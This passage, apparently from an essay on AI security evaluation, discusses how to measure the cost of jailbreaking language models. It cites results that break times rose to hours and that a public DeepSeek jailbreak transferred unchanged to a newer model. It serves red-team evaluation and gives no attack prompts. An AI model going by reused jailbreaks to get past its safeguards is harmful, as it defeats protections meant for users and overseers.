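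Measuring how long an expert takes captures some of this skill. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, although every system tested still broke. That is real progress for the defenders, but the number of hours, like the dollar cost, depends on who is attacking.

An attack also costs less once someone shares it. *Security Stress Test* (2026), another FAR.AI study, found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so later attackers could copy it for almost nothing. A cost estimate therefore applies to a particular date and attacker. Evaluators could make it more informative by giving separate figures for a beginner with public jailbreaks, an expert, and an automated attacker that adapts to the target.
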